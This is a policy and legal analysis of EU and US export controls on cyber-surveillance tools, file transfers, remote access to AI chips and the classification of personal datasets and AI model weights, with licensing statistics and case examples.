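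SIPRI suggests clearer candidates. One is a service that tricks a mobile operator's servers into revealing a phone's location. Another is a data-retention system, which stores intercepted material so that police or intelligence officers can search it later. Germany and Spain already have data-retention systems on their national lists, but the EU lists neither product. Both are easier to describe as covert surveillance tools than face recognition is.

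SIPRI also hopes that Article 5 will cover products with large civilian markets, such as vulnerability scanners, which look for weaknesses in a network, and deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of internet traffic. It says the existing list covers only tools made for police and intelligence agencies, because governments do not want to disrupt trade in ordinary security products. But under the "main purpose" test, Article 5 covers a civilian tool only if it was designed mainly for surveillance. A scanner written to help companies protect themselves does not meet that test just because a hostile government buys it. The Article 5 catch-all can still cover new surveillance tools before they are added to the list.

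While the guidelines were in draft, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked for the text to exclude general-purpose laptops and servers. It also asked for the text to say explicitly that the definition does not cover facial detection, which finds a face in an image without identifying the person. The final text does neither. Exporters had also asked for practical examples, but SIPRI notes that the guidelines include no case studies. SIPRI thinks uncertainty among exporters is one likely reason for the limited use of the catch-all up to October 2024.

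### Applications, licences and refusals in 2024

EU member states received 320 licence applications for cyber-surveillance items in 2024, issued 293 licences and made 13 refusals, according to the European Commission. The applications covered 71 destinations. Most of the applications (233) were for telecommunications interception systems, followed by communication monitoring software (46) and intrusion software (18).

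In 2023 member states issued 330 licences and refused 20. The Commission describes the number of licences as "rather stable" and sees an end to the rise that began in 2020, although the number fell by 11% in 2024. Refusals fell from about 6% of decisions in 2023 to about 4% in 2024. For other dual-use items, between 2% and 3% of decisions on individual licences in 2024 were refusals. Authorities therefore seem to examine surveillance exports more critically than other dual-use exports, but they still approve nearly all of them.

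Refusals may have fallen because authorities became more lenient or because exporters learned which sales to avoid. A few large or unusual applications in 2023 could also explain the fall, since the difference is only seven refusals. The totals also don't show how every application ended. Licences and refusals add up to 306, 14 fewer than the number of applications. Some applicants may have withdrawn, and authorities may have decided some cases in a later year than they received them.

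These figures cover both listed and unlisted products, so they are a poor guide to how Article 5 works. The three largest types account for 297 of the 320 applications. If authorities counted each application once and under its own type, at most 23 were for internet-surveillance systems, forensic tools and all unlisted products combined. This fits SIPRI's impression that authorities and exporters had made little use of the catch-all. Even an exact number of licences for unlisted products would leave out exporters who never realised that the rules applied to them.

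The figures may also leave out some surveillance exports. Sweden's licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that it did not give the Commission complete information, for reasons of secrecy. The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Trade data showed exports to India from 2023 onwards, but Sweden reported no applications or licences for cyber-surveillance items in 2023. The authority pointed to the guidelines, under which forensic tools that are not specially designed for covert surveillance do not count as cyber-surveillance items. This reading is plausible, because police often use such tools on phones they have seized openly.

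Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole, and it certainly is one in the statistics. This does not mean MSAB can export freely, because a forensic tool that matches entry 5A004.b needs a licence whether or not it is also a cyber-surveillance item. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone in India had used MSAB's products against dissidents.

### The Human Rights Watch study of 2026

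Between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch tried to find out which surveillance technologies EU countries had exported, and to where. It filed freedom of information requests with the licensing authorities of all 27 member states and with the Commission, asking for the export data that the states had sent to the Commission. Seven states supplied documents. Eight authorities, two of them regional bodies in the same country, replied that they had reported no such exports in the previous five years. The other 12 requests failed, including those to France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain.

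Two of the governments that refused had e-mailed the Commission to ask how to answer, and both copied its suggested wording almost word for word. Human Rights Watch obtained the e-mails through a further request. Another government refused to release its data while a version was available on its own ministry's website.

The documents that did arrive mostly listed technologies and destinations separately, so the researchers could match the two only in special cases. In 2023, for example, Polish companies applied to export only one type of cyber-surveillance technology, telecommunications interception systems, and the authorities refused no applications. Rwanda was among the destinations, so the export to Rwanda must have been an interception system. Bulgaria's figures, which covered licences instead of applications, showed that it had licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both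 for Azerbaijan in 2022.

Both destination governments have a record of using surveillance against their critics. According to Human Rights Watch, Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Security researchers have found substantial evidence that Azerbaijan was also a Pegasus customer, whose targets in Armenia included journalists, activists and a United Nations worker. Azerbaijan had a documented history of spying on journalists before the Bulgarian exports.

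The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the sale to Rwanda and found no risk of human rights violations. The Bulgarian ministry said it does not allow exports that conflict with the country's human rights commitments, but it would not discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. Neither ministry explained how the authorities reached a favourable view of the customer.

The two cases are strong evidence that authorities license surveillance technology for governments with poor records. The data does not identify the seller, the product or the receiving agency, so the cases are not evidence that anyone misused these particular products. Circles, a company affiliated with the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, has a licence to export from Bulgaria, but Human Rights Watch found nothing in the data to connect it with Azerbaijan. Both cases involve types of technology on the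 control list, so the exporters already needed licences, and the authorities granted them. A broader catch-all would not have changed the outcome, but a duty to refuse risky exports might have.

Human Rights Watch mainly criticises how the Commission publishes the data. Article 26 of the regulation requires the annual report to include the number of applications for cyber-surveillance items "by item", the member state and destinations concerned, and the decisions. Human Rights Watch interprets this as requiring the information to be presented together, so that the public can see which technology went from which member state to which destination. But under separate reporting guidelines from January 2024, member states fill in four spreadsheets, for applications by technology, applications by destination, total licences and total refusals. Readers of the 2024 figures can see that there were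 18 applications for intrusion software and 71 destinations, but cannot tell which destinations the spyware was for or whether the authorities approved the applications.

The Commission told Human Rights Watch that only a few companies were exporting such items when it drew up the reporting guidelines, so more detailed figures might reveal who they were or breach commercial confidentiality. Human Rights Watch replies that the data contains no company names and that EU statistics law protects information about identifiable businesses, not totals by country and technology. Its news release on the study also quotes the Commission as saying that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions" (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

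The Commission has a point, because that law also protects businesses that a reader could identify indirectly. If a small country has only one maker of interception systems, anyone who knows the industry could identify the seller from a line showing that the country exported such a system to Rwanda. This justifies leaving out the exporting country, but not separating technology from destination across the whole EU. The Commission also worries that detailed figures could help foreign suppliers undercut restrictive decisions, for example by showing them which customer has just been turned away. That concern applies to refusals, but has little relevance to licences already granted. An EU-wide table of licences by technology and destination, without the exporting states, would protect most sellers and still show which governments had received spyware systems from Europe.

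## When does sending or opening a file count as an export?

A licence requirement applies only when someone exports a controlled item. An export is easy to identify when the item is a machine tool, but harder when it is a file, which can cross a border encrypted while its owner keeps the only decryption key, or stay on one server while people in other countries use it.

Take an AI developer whose model has one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A one-gigabit link carries a billion bits a second, so it can move the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. An upload that starts after lunch is over before the licensing office closes. Suppose also that the file is on a control list, which is a separate question, and that the developer has kept it secret, since the exemptions for published information could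 otherwise change the answers. EU and US law then treat five things the developer might do as follows:

| What the developer does | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Ships the file abroad on a drive | Export | Export |
| Uploads it to a foreign server | Export, if the server is outside the EU | Export |
| Uploads it in encrypted form | Probably an export | Not an export, if the upload meets four conditions |
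| Shows it to a foreign employee at home | Not an export | Depends on whether the file is technology, source code or object code |
| Answers a foreign user's queries | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Sending the file abroad

In the EU, a drive that leaves under a customs export procedure is an export like any other shipment of goods. Article 2 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 also treats intangible transfers of software and technology as exports. These include transmission by e-mail, telephone or any other electronic means to a destination outside the EU's customs territory. For example, an engineer who reads out a controlled formula over the phone to a customer in Brazil has exported it.

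The EU definition also includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. Suppose a French developer leaves the one-terabyte file on a server in Paris and gives a partner in São Paulo a login that permits downloads. The developer has made the file available in Brazil without sending it. The regulation does not specify whether the partner must download the file for this to count as an export, so a cautious exporter would get a licence before issuing the login.

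Whether an upload counts as an export depends on where the server is. A French developer that copies a file to a server in Frankfurt has not exported it, because the file is still inside the EU customs territory. Copying it to a server in Virginia is an export, although a general authorisation may well cover it.

The US definition of an export is in section 734.13 of the EAR, reproduced on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* page. It covers any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, including taking an item out in person. A developer in Boston exports a file by posting a drive, flying out with a laptop that holds a copy, or uploading it to Frankfurt. Stops on the way do not change the destination, so sending a drive to Brazil through Germany is an export to Brazil and needs whatever licence the EAR requires for Brazil.

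Sending a file abroad counts as an export even if nobody there opens it. This makes the rule simple, but it also means the rule applies to a company that rents storage abroad for its own backups and doesn't intend to share them with anyone.

### Uploading an encrypted file

BIS dealt with the backup problem in 2016 by exempting some encrypted files. Section 734.18, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, provides that sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

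1. The material is unclassified.
2. End-to-end encryption protects it.
3. The encryption meets a US government standard (FIPS 140-2 or a successor) and follows official guidance on managing keys, or is at least as effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores it in a country in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

End-to-end encryption here means that the file stays unreadable between the sender's secure network and the recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so the exclusion covers a company that stores its own backups. Data passing through the internet does not count as stored, so the exclusion still applies if some of the developer's packets cross an embargoed country on the way.

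Many ordinary cloud services would fail the second condition. If the storage company encrypts files after they arrive and keeps the keys, it has received them in readable form and, as a third party, can decrypt them. The developer in Boston has to encrypt the terabyte before uploading it and keep the key. The upload then isn't an export, though it still takes about 2.2 hours because encryption barely changes a file's size.

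The export happens only if and when someone abroad gets the means to read the file. The EAR's term for this is "access information", which can be a password, a decryption key or a file location, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Sending a short key by text message can therefore have the same legal effect as shipping a terabyte of data. Section 734.15, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, requires anyone who causes a release in this way to have the same authorisation as for an ordinary export, even if the release is "to yourself". On a plain reading, this covers a thief who uses a stolen key.

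For model weights, the exclusion is useful mainly for storage and transport. Running a model normally requires decrypted weights, so a developer that serves customers from a data centre in Frankfurt must decrypt the file there, and has then sent a usable copy to Germany.

The EU regulation has no matching exclusion. An encrypted file is still software or technology transmitted by electronic means, so, read literally, the regulation treats a French developer that uploads one to a server in Virginia as having exported it. The developer could argue that uploading unreadable data makes nothing available to anyone. The national authorities that apply the regulation could accept that argument, but the developer would be wise to ask them before uploading.

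### Showing the file to a foreign employee

Under the EU definition, whether something is an export does not depend on nationality. A Chinese citizen who works in Paris can open the file at the office without anyone exporting it. If the same employee opens it from a hotel in Shanghai, the employer has exported it by making it available outside the EU. A separate rule on technical assistance can apply to training given inside the EU to a visitor who lives elsewhere, but only in connection with the weapons and military uses in the older catch-all controls.

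US law also treats giving controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For example, an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not cover US permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

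The central term is "release." A company releases technology or source code when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code, or when people exchange it orally or in writing. Letting a foreign visitor study a machine's drawings is a release, and so is telling the visitor how the machine works, but walking the visitor past the sealed machine is not.

The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run. An employer in Boston can give a foreign employee the object code of a controlled program without a licence, but may need one to show the employee its source code. E-mailing the same object code to Lyon is an ordinary export.

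The regulation gives no reason for treating source code and object code differently, but it may be that source code reveals more. A programmer can learn from source code how the software works and take that knowledge home without carrying anything. Object code reveals very little without laborious reverse engineering. An employee who uses a program in Boston learns what it does but not how to write it, and taking a copy abroad is an ordinary export.

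Model weights fit this scheme badly. They are at least as unreadable as object code, which is a reason to treat them the same way. But the former US entry for weights classed them as technology, which is subject to the deemed-export rule, and since that entry was removed, no classification code has settled how weights should be treated. An AI company with staff from thirty countries might need licences for many of its own engineers if weights are technology, but none for work in the United States if they are object code.

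Even if the weights are technology, showing them on a screen may not reveal anything. At 5,000 numbers per screen, the example file fills 200 million screens, and an employee viewing one per second nonstop would need more than six years to see them all. But section 734.13 covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology. An employer that copies the file onto the employee's own drive has transferred it, even if the employee never looks at the numbers.

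### Using software without receiving it

In the cases so far, the foreign person has received a file or at least seen one. Cloud computing lets people use software and chips without doing either. BIS worked out its position on this in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins summarise.

In 2009 BIS concluded that if a customer uses a provider's rented computing power to create controlled technology and then downloads the result in another country, the customer, not the provider, is the exporter. In 2011 BIS added that the provider therefore doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT workers who can access its customers' data.

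The 2014 opinion concerned what BIS called a "cloud-based storefront", now better known as software as a service, in which customers use a program on the seller's servers without downloading it. BIS concluded that this involves no export of software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has attached conditions to this position over the years. Foreign users must be unable to download the software, and must not receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology.

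The last condition matters because remote access to software differs from remote access to technology. A user in another country who runs a hosted program receives its results, but one who opens a hosted blueprint receives the blueprint itself, even if there is no download button. For this reason, the law firm Freshfields warns in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that remote access to controlled technology can already be an export.

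Latham & Watkins point out that the opinions depend on their facts and address cloud providers more than cloud users. The 2011 opinion, for instance, protects a cloud company whose foreign technician could open the example file. It does not establish that the developer who stored the file there in readable form is also protected, so that developer has a good reason to encrypt it.

A US company that sends a foreign police force a copy of listed monitoring-centre software, the kind that charts a suspect's contacts, exports a controlled item. If the company instead keeps the program in Virginia and gives the police a web login, it exports no software on BIS's reasoning in the 2014 opinion, even though the effect on the people under surveillance would be the same. Other US rules may still stop the sale, such as sanctions or the limits on supporting certain activities. The EU phrase "making available"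 gives a regulator a stronger basis for controlling this kind of access, but it is open to argument whether a login makes the program itself available.

A foreign user who types questions into a chatbot is in much the same position as the storefront's customer. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, and the user never receives the one-terabyte file. The 2014 opinion suggests that the model is not exported, but that reading became harder to defend when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them.

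Congress was first concerned about rented chips. From 2022 BIS restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites reports that put the rented capacity at the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the reports are right, renting raises China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

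### The Remote Access Security Act

The House bill H.R. 2683, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would regulate remote access without changing the definition of export. ECRA already covers three other acts: export, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. Remote access would mean that a foreign person uses a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. It would count only if the Secretary of Commerce determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

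The bill would give BIS power to require licences for such access and to penalise people who obtain or provide it without one. The bill would not itself ban anything, and BIS would have to write regulations specifying the items, the customers and the licensing policy. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of its plans but would not need their approval.

The definition could cause trouble for cloud companies because it covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Those words describe the access, not the person who provides it, so negligence might mean a provider's failure to check its customers or a customer's failure to check the rules. Criminal liability would keep its existing standard of intent, so carelessness alone would risk civil penalties.

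An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. In the House debate, Bill Huizenga of Michigan said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22.

The bill's text goes further than that slogan. It covers every item subject to the EAR, which includes nearly everything in the United States and most American products elsewhere, whether or not they are on the control list. The text in the Congressional Record also applies to foreign persons in general, although Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it concerned "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A later administration could use the same power to control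 a German company's access to American design software. It would have to find a serious risk first, but the bill leaves that judgment to the Secretary.

According to IAPS, the Senate bill, S. 3519, which Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is narrower in three ways. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List. It applies only to governments, companies and people connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. And it covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents more or less bare computers and installs its own software.

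The third limit could defeat part of the purpose. The Senate bill would cover a Chinese developer that rents bare servers to train a trillion-parameter model but, as it stands, not one that hands its data to a managed training service on the same chips. IAPS recommends adding such managed platforms. It warns against casually extending the power to all finished software services, as the House text appears to do, because this could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software and clear authority over access to AI models. It does not rule out such authority if Congress sets the limits carefully.

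The recommendation on platforms is sound, because the harm that worries Congress is the training run, whoever installs the software. The limits on items and countries do little to weaken the bill against that harm, since the advanced chips are already on the control list and the sponsors' speeches are almost entirely about China.

At the end of July 2026 the Senate had still not voted on the bill. Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved that month to add three export-control measures to the defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott agreed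 to attach three export-control bills led by the AI Overwatch Act. Scott's Senate Banking Committee also has the Remote Access Security Act before it.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A presidential order now requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

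Senator McCormick has argued that BIS has no authority to license remote access. The rule avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips instead. Under a new section, 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS decides each application case by case. A Chinese customer's remote use of the chips still does not count as an export.

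"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or roughly 0.1% of the 670,000 that Chinese companies reportedly rent.

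The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Linked data centers are sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social network shows its users.

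The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, then rents all of them to a Chinese AI company two years later. Although no chip moves, the change of use can count as a transfer within Malaysia, for which the data centre needs a licence. This comes very close to regulating remote access itself. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

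Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable. Operators could reasonably have relied on BIS's cloud opinions when they signed the contracts for those deployments. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. That seems right, because the 2014 opinion on hosted software survives, but a company that rents out large numbers of advanced chips abroad can no longer ignore who uses them.

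BIS had already used chip licences in a similar way in a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, which required Chinese buyers of certain chips to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Both measures apply only when a chip crosses a border or its use changes abroad. If the Chinese AI company rents 2,000 H100s in Texas instead of Malaysia, the November rule appears not to apply, because nobody exports or re-exports those chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence in Texas too.

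## Do existing definitions already cover a personal dataset or a trained model?

The rules on uploads, logins and encryption apply only if the file is a good, software or technology in the legal sense. A personal dataset is usually none of these. A trained model sold together with the program that runs it is almost certainly software. Weights on their own are harder to classify, and regulators and scholars have put them in different categories.

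No court appears to have ruled on whether a dataset or a set of weights is a dual-use item. The EU's non-binding guidelines on cyber-surveillance items help on some points, and in 2025 the US government classed weights as technology in a list entry it has since removed. Most other answers are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

### Why most personal data falls outside the definitions

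The argument that dual-use controls do not cover personal data has three premises:

1. The controls apply only to goods, software and technology.
2. A personal dataset is neither a good nor software, because it is not a physical thing and contains no instructions.
3. It is not technology, because nobody needs it to develop, produce or use a product.

The first premise comes from the law. Guidelines that the Council of the European Union approved in 2024 apply that law to surveillance products, which exporters have to classify as goods, technology or software.

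A dataset is almost never software, because it doesn't instruct a computer to do anything. A row in a location history might read "device 4471, 52.37 north, 4.90 east, 08:15". A program can read the row and put a dot on a map, but the row itself contains no instructions. If the seller includes a search program, that program is software, but the rows are still data. A hard drive that holds the rows is a good, but it is an ordinary drive whatever data it holds.

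The third premise is easier to attack. Kolja Brockmann's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* (SIPRI) quotes the Wassenaar list of forms that technical data may take, which includes "tables", and a location history is a table. A tracking program also needs records to search, so someone could argue that the records are information necessary for its "use".

This reading is too broad, because it would also make every letter "technology" for word processors and every X-ray "technology" for the software that displays it. A table must contain information about how to make or use something. For most of the control list, that information must also be "peculiarly responsible" for the function that put the product on the list. A tracking program has the same functions whether its user loads the records of two million real phones or two hundred invented ones. An authority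 could still try the broad reading, since the definition doesn't expressly exclude personal data, but the interpretation would be strained.

Official texts support the narrow reading but don't settle the matter. Recital 8 of the EU regulation describes surveillance items that collect or analyse data, "including biometrics data", from information systems. Biometric data is therefore something the item processes. According to the guidelines, the items should also have "precise technical capabilities for the processing of data", and a dataset can't process anything. The US list mentions personal data in its entry for encryption equipment, but in an exemption for smart cards designed to protect such data.

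The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also responded to data-driven surveillance without controlling data. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips, partly because foreign security services could use AI to process "huge amounts of data" and track citizens, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This is only weak evidence about the definitions, because the services were watching their own citizens, whose data was already in those countries.

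### When a dataset can count as technology

Existing definitions are more likely to cover a dataset that somebody has prepared to build a particular product. Brockmann writes that raw training data "is not inherently enabling". Developers usually have to structure, label, reduce and augment it, and these steps increasingly reflect what the finished model is meant to do. An exporter can therefore look at the labels for evidence that the data is "required" for a listed item.

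Suppose a company is building an internet surveillance system of the kind in entry 5A001.j. One of the functions that put such a system on the list is mapping who is in touch with whom. To train that part, the company collects ten million real messages, and its analysts label the relationship behind each one, such as relative, colleague or courier. Entry 5E001 covers technology for developing the system, and the labels are used to train one of its controlled functions. There is therefore a good case that the labelled set is controlled technology. The case is much weaker for the same messages without labels, since a developer could use them for a spam filter or a translation program. Both conclusions are inferences from the "required" test.

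A labelled face dataset is a more obvious surveillance product, but it is not required for any item on the present lists. The Wassenaar and EU lists have no entry for face recognition, and a 2024 US proposal to add one produced no final rule. A million portraits labelled by name, angle and lighting would therefore not normally be listed technology. Brockmann suggests adding entries for sensitive AI technologies such as face recognition, with parameters for the related software and technology that would make training data easier to classify. An exporter could then check the dataset against the entry's wording.

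Catch-all controls can apply to unlisted products. Suppose a company labels photographs of soldiers so that a drone maker in a country under an arms embargo can train a targeting model. The labelled set is plausibly information necessary for developing the drone, which is a good, so the military catch-all might apply. Here too, the exporter's best evidence is the purpose of the labels. Brockmann notes that many arms producers prepare or commission their own training data, which makes this purpose easier to see. An official has much less evidence of purpose when a dataset is sold off the shelf for many uses.

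The definition of technology also includes technical assistance, which data can accompany. If a German engineer helps a foreign manufacturer develop a listed interception system and brings a sample of real call records to show how the decoder should sort them, the help may need a licence. The records are part of the export to the extent that they show how the system should work. Similarly, the US entry for encryption technology expressly includes technical data that results from evaluating security features. A test report can therefore count as technology, but only because of what it reveals about the product.

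In all these cases the law would control the dataset because of what someone could learn from it about a product. Ten million invented messages would need a licence on the same ground as ten million real ones if their labels were equally good. This is a poor fit for the worry about bulk personal data, which is that a leak would harm the people in it. That harm plays no part in the classification, so an exporter could easily need a licence only for the less dangerous of two files.

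### Are model weights software, technology or neither?

A model with two inputs and two weights, 0.8 and −0.5, illustrates the difficulty. A program multiplies the first input by 0.8, multiplies the second by −0.5 and adds the results, so inputs of 10 and 4 give 8 − 2 = 6. The weights file contains only the two numbers, while the instructions to multiply and add are in the program.

Changing the second weight from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the answer to 10, although the program stays the same. In this sense the weights determine what the program does, which is the main reason to call them software. The 2025 framework similarly described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations", and added that a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs.

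The legal definition of a program requires "a sequence of instructions", and 0.8 and −0.5 are not instructions. One can argue that weights still qualify because the definition also covers forms that someone can convert into executable instructions. A programmer could write the small model out as "multiply the first input by 0.8", and could in principle do the same for a model with a trillion weights. But the programmer would also need the architecture, which determines what each weight multiplies. The better reading is that a bare file of numbers probably isn't software, but weights packaged with their architecture and running code are.

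US law already has one precedent for classifying a file by what it can do. Under a note in the control list, BIS controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value", and treats it like equipment for licensing. Weights are similar, since people want them for what they do and learn almost nothing by reading them. However, BIS needed an express note to give encryption software this status, and no such note exists for weights.

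Classifying weights as technology avoids the problem with instructions. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are "the actual technology item itself". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay from the same month, argues that weights and architecture together are the entire working model, so access to weights is probably a release of technology.

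That reasoning has a gap, because if weights and architecture are the whole working model, they look more like a product than like information about how to make or use one. The argument is stronger if the product is the program that runs the model, because a user can't get useful answers from that program without the weights. The US definition of technology allows this argument because it covers information for software. The EU definition refers only to goods, so the argument works there for the weights of a drone's guidance model but is doubtful for those of a chatbot.

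Weights can also be information for making another model. A company that receives a model can train it further into a new one at a small fraction of the original cost. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) warns that people who obtain a model's parameters can readily adapt them to harmful purposes. On this view, the original weights are an input to the "development" of the new model. They would count as required technology only if the new model were a listed item, or part of one, and the original weights gave it the controlled function.

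A model might contain controlled technology in the ordinary sense. An article in Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that US law controls, such as code for a missile guidance system. If a model has memorised a controlled design and will reproduce it on request, sending the weights abroad seems similar to sending the design on a drive. This argument applies only to models that contain such information, and the exporter may not know what a model has memorised.

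The remaining possibility is that weights are neither software nor technology. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a work on copyright, gives this view some support. It describes weights as "series of numerical values" and argues that copyright probably doesn't protect most of them, because an automated process, not a human author, sets the individual numbers. This distinguishes weights from ordinary programs, but it doesn't exempt them from export control, because export law has no authorship requirement. A table of measurements recorded by a machine, for example, can be technology if an engineer needs it to build a listed product.

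### How regulators have classified weights

BIS classified model weights as technology in its 2025 entry, 4E091, although the same document had called models software programs. The entry covered "any value learned during training". This wording describes weights by their origin, so an exporter did not have to decide whether they were instructions for a computer or information for a person.

While the entry was on the list, it formally classified the models it covered. Nobody appears to have tested in court whether weights fit ECRA's definition of technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the rule without ever enforcing it. The 2025 choice therefore no longer binds anyone, though it is good evidence of how BIS might classify weights again.

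In June 2026 the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement on two named models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. If the models themselves were the controlled item, the department was treating a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a progression of US controls from chips to weights to models. The letter also restricted "release of the model" to foreign nationals. Because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code, the department must have either considered a model to be one of these or overlooked the point.

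In 2020, BIS controlled a different kind of AI product as software when it restricted programs for automated geospatial analysis, which find features in satellite and aerial images. That control covered a specific application, so it doesn't decide how to classify weights that developers send without a program.

The EU has no equivalent entry, and its guidelines on cyber-surveillance items mention artificial intelligence only as part of larger systems. SIPRI concludes that trained models may be software or "conceivably" technology, and reports that many states are unsure how to apply the definitions. To control a model as software, an authority would usually have to show that the developer "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item, whereas controlling it as technology would require showing that it is "required" for one. A general-purpose chatbot would normally fail both tests.

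### Four cases under the EU definition

The EU definition of a cyber-surveillance item covers unlisted products, so it illustrates how these arguments work in practice. The cases below concern only whether an export meets the definition. Whether it then needs a licence depends on the separate conditions about repression in Article 5.

| Export | Dual-use item? | "Specially designed"? | "Covert"? | Likely result |
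|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a face-recognition model built for covert tracking | Yes with the program; disputed without it | Yes | Yes | Covered with the program; uncertain without it |
| General-purpose language model used on intercepted messages | Yes with the program | No | Yes | Not covered |
| Location histories of two million phones | No | Not relevant | Usually | Not covered |
| Complete system sold with a model and data | Yes | Depends on the system's main purpose | Depends on what the public can expect | Possibly covered |

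Suppose a developer trains a face-recognition model for an interior ministry, and the contract says the ministry wants to follow people across a city's cameras without their knowledge. The model is therefore designed mainly for covert surveillance. If the developer supplies it with the software that runs it and the ministry uses it on recorded video, official guidance strongly supports treating the product as a cyber-surveillance item.

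The outcome is less certain if the developer sends only the weights and the ministry runs them with a free program from the internet. The developer could argue that weights are numbers, which have no "technical capabilities" of their own. An authority could reasonably reply that the weights are the only part designed for surveillance, and that exempting them would let the developer avoid the control by leaving out a free program. But this reply is an inference from the regulation's purpose, and the authority would still have to explain why weights alone are software or technology.

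A police force in another country installs a general-purpose language model and uses it to summarise intercepted messages. The surveillance is covert because the senders don't know that anyone is reading, and the model analyses data from a telecommunication system. But its developer built it mainly to answer questions, write and translate, so it is not "specially designed" for covert surveillance and does not meet the definition. This conclusion follows closely from the "main purpose" test in the guidelines, although the guidelines do not discuss language models.

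Further training can change whether a model is covered. If a contractor trains the same model on intercepted chats, teaches it a criminal network's slang and sells it to police forces as an interception tool, the contractor has arguably made a new product with a new main purpose. Its export could then fall within the definition, even though the original developer's would not. The modified model might even match control list entry 5D001.e, which covers software "specially designed or modified" for law enforcement monitoring, if it also had the entry's other functions, such as searching by phone number and mapping contacts.

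Two million phones, each producing 100 location records a day at 40 bytes a record, generate about 2.9 terabytes a year. Suppose a broker collects these records for advertising and then sells them to a foreign security service. The phone owners have no reason to expect this, so the surveillance is probably covert under the guidelines. The records concern natural persons and come from telecommunication systems.

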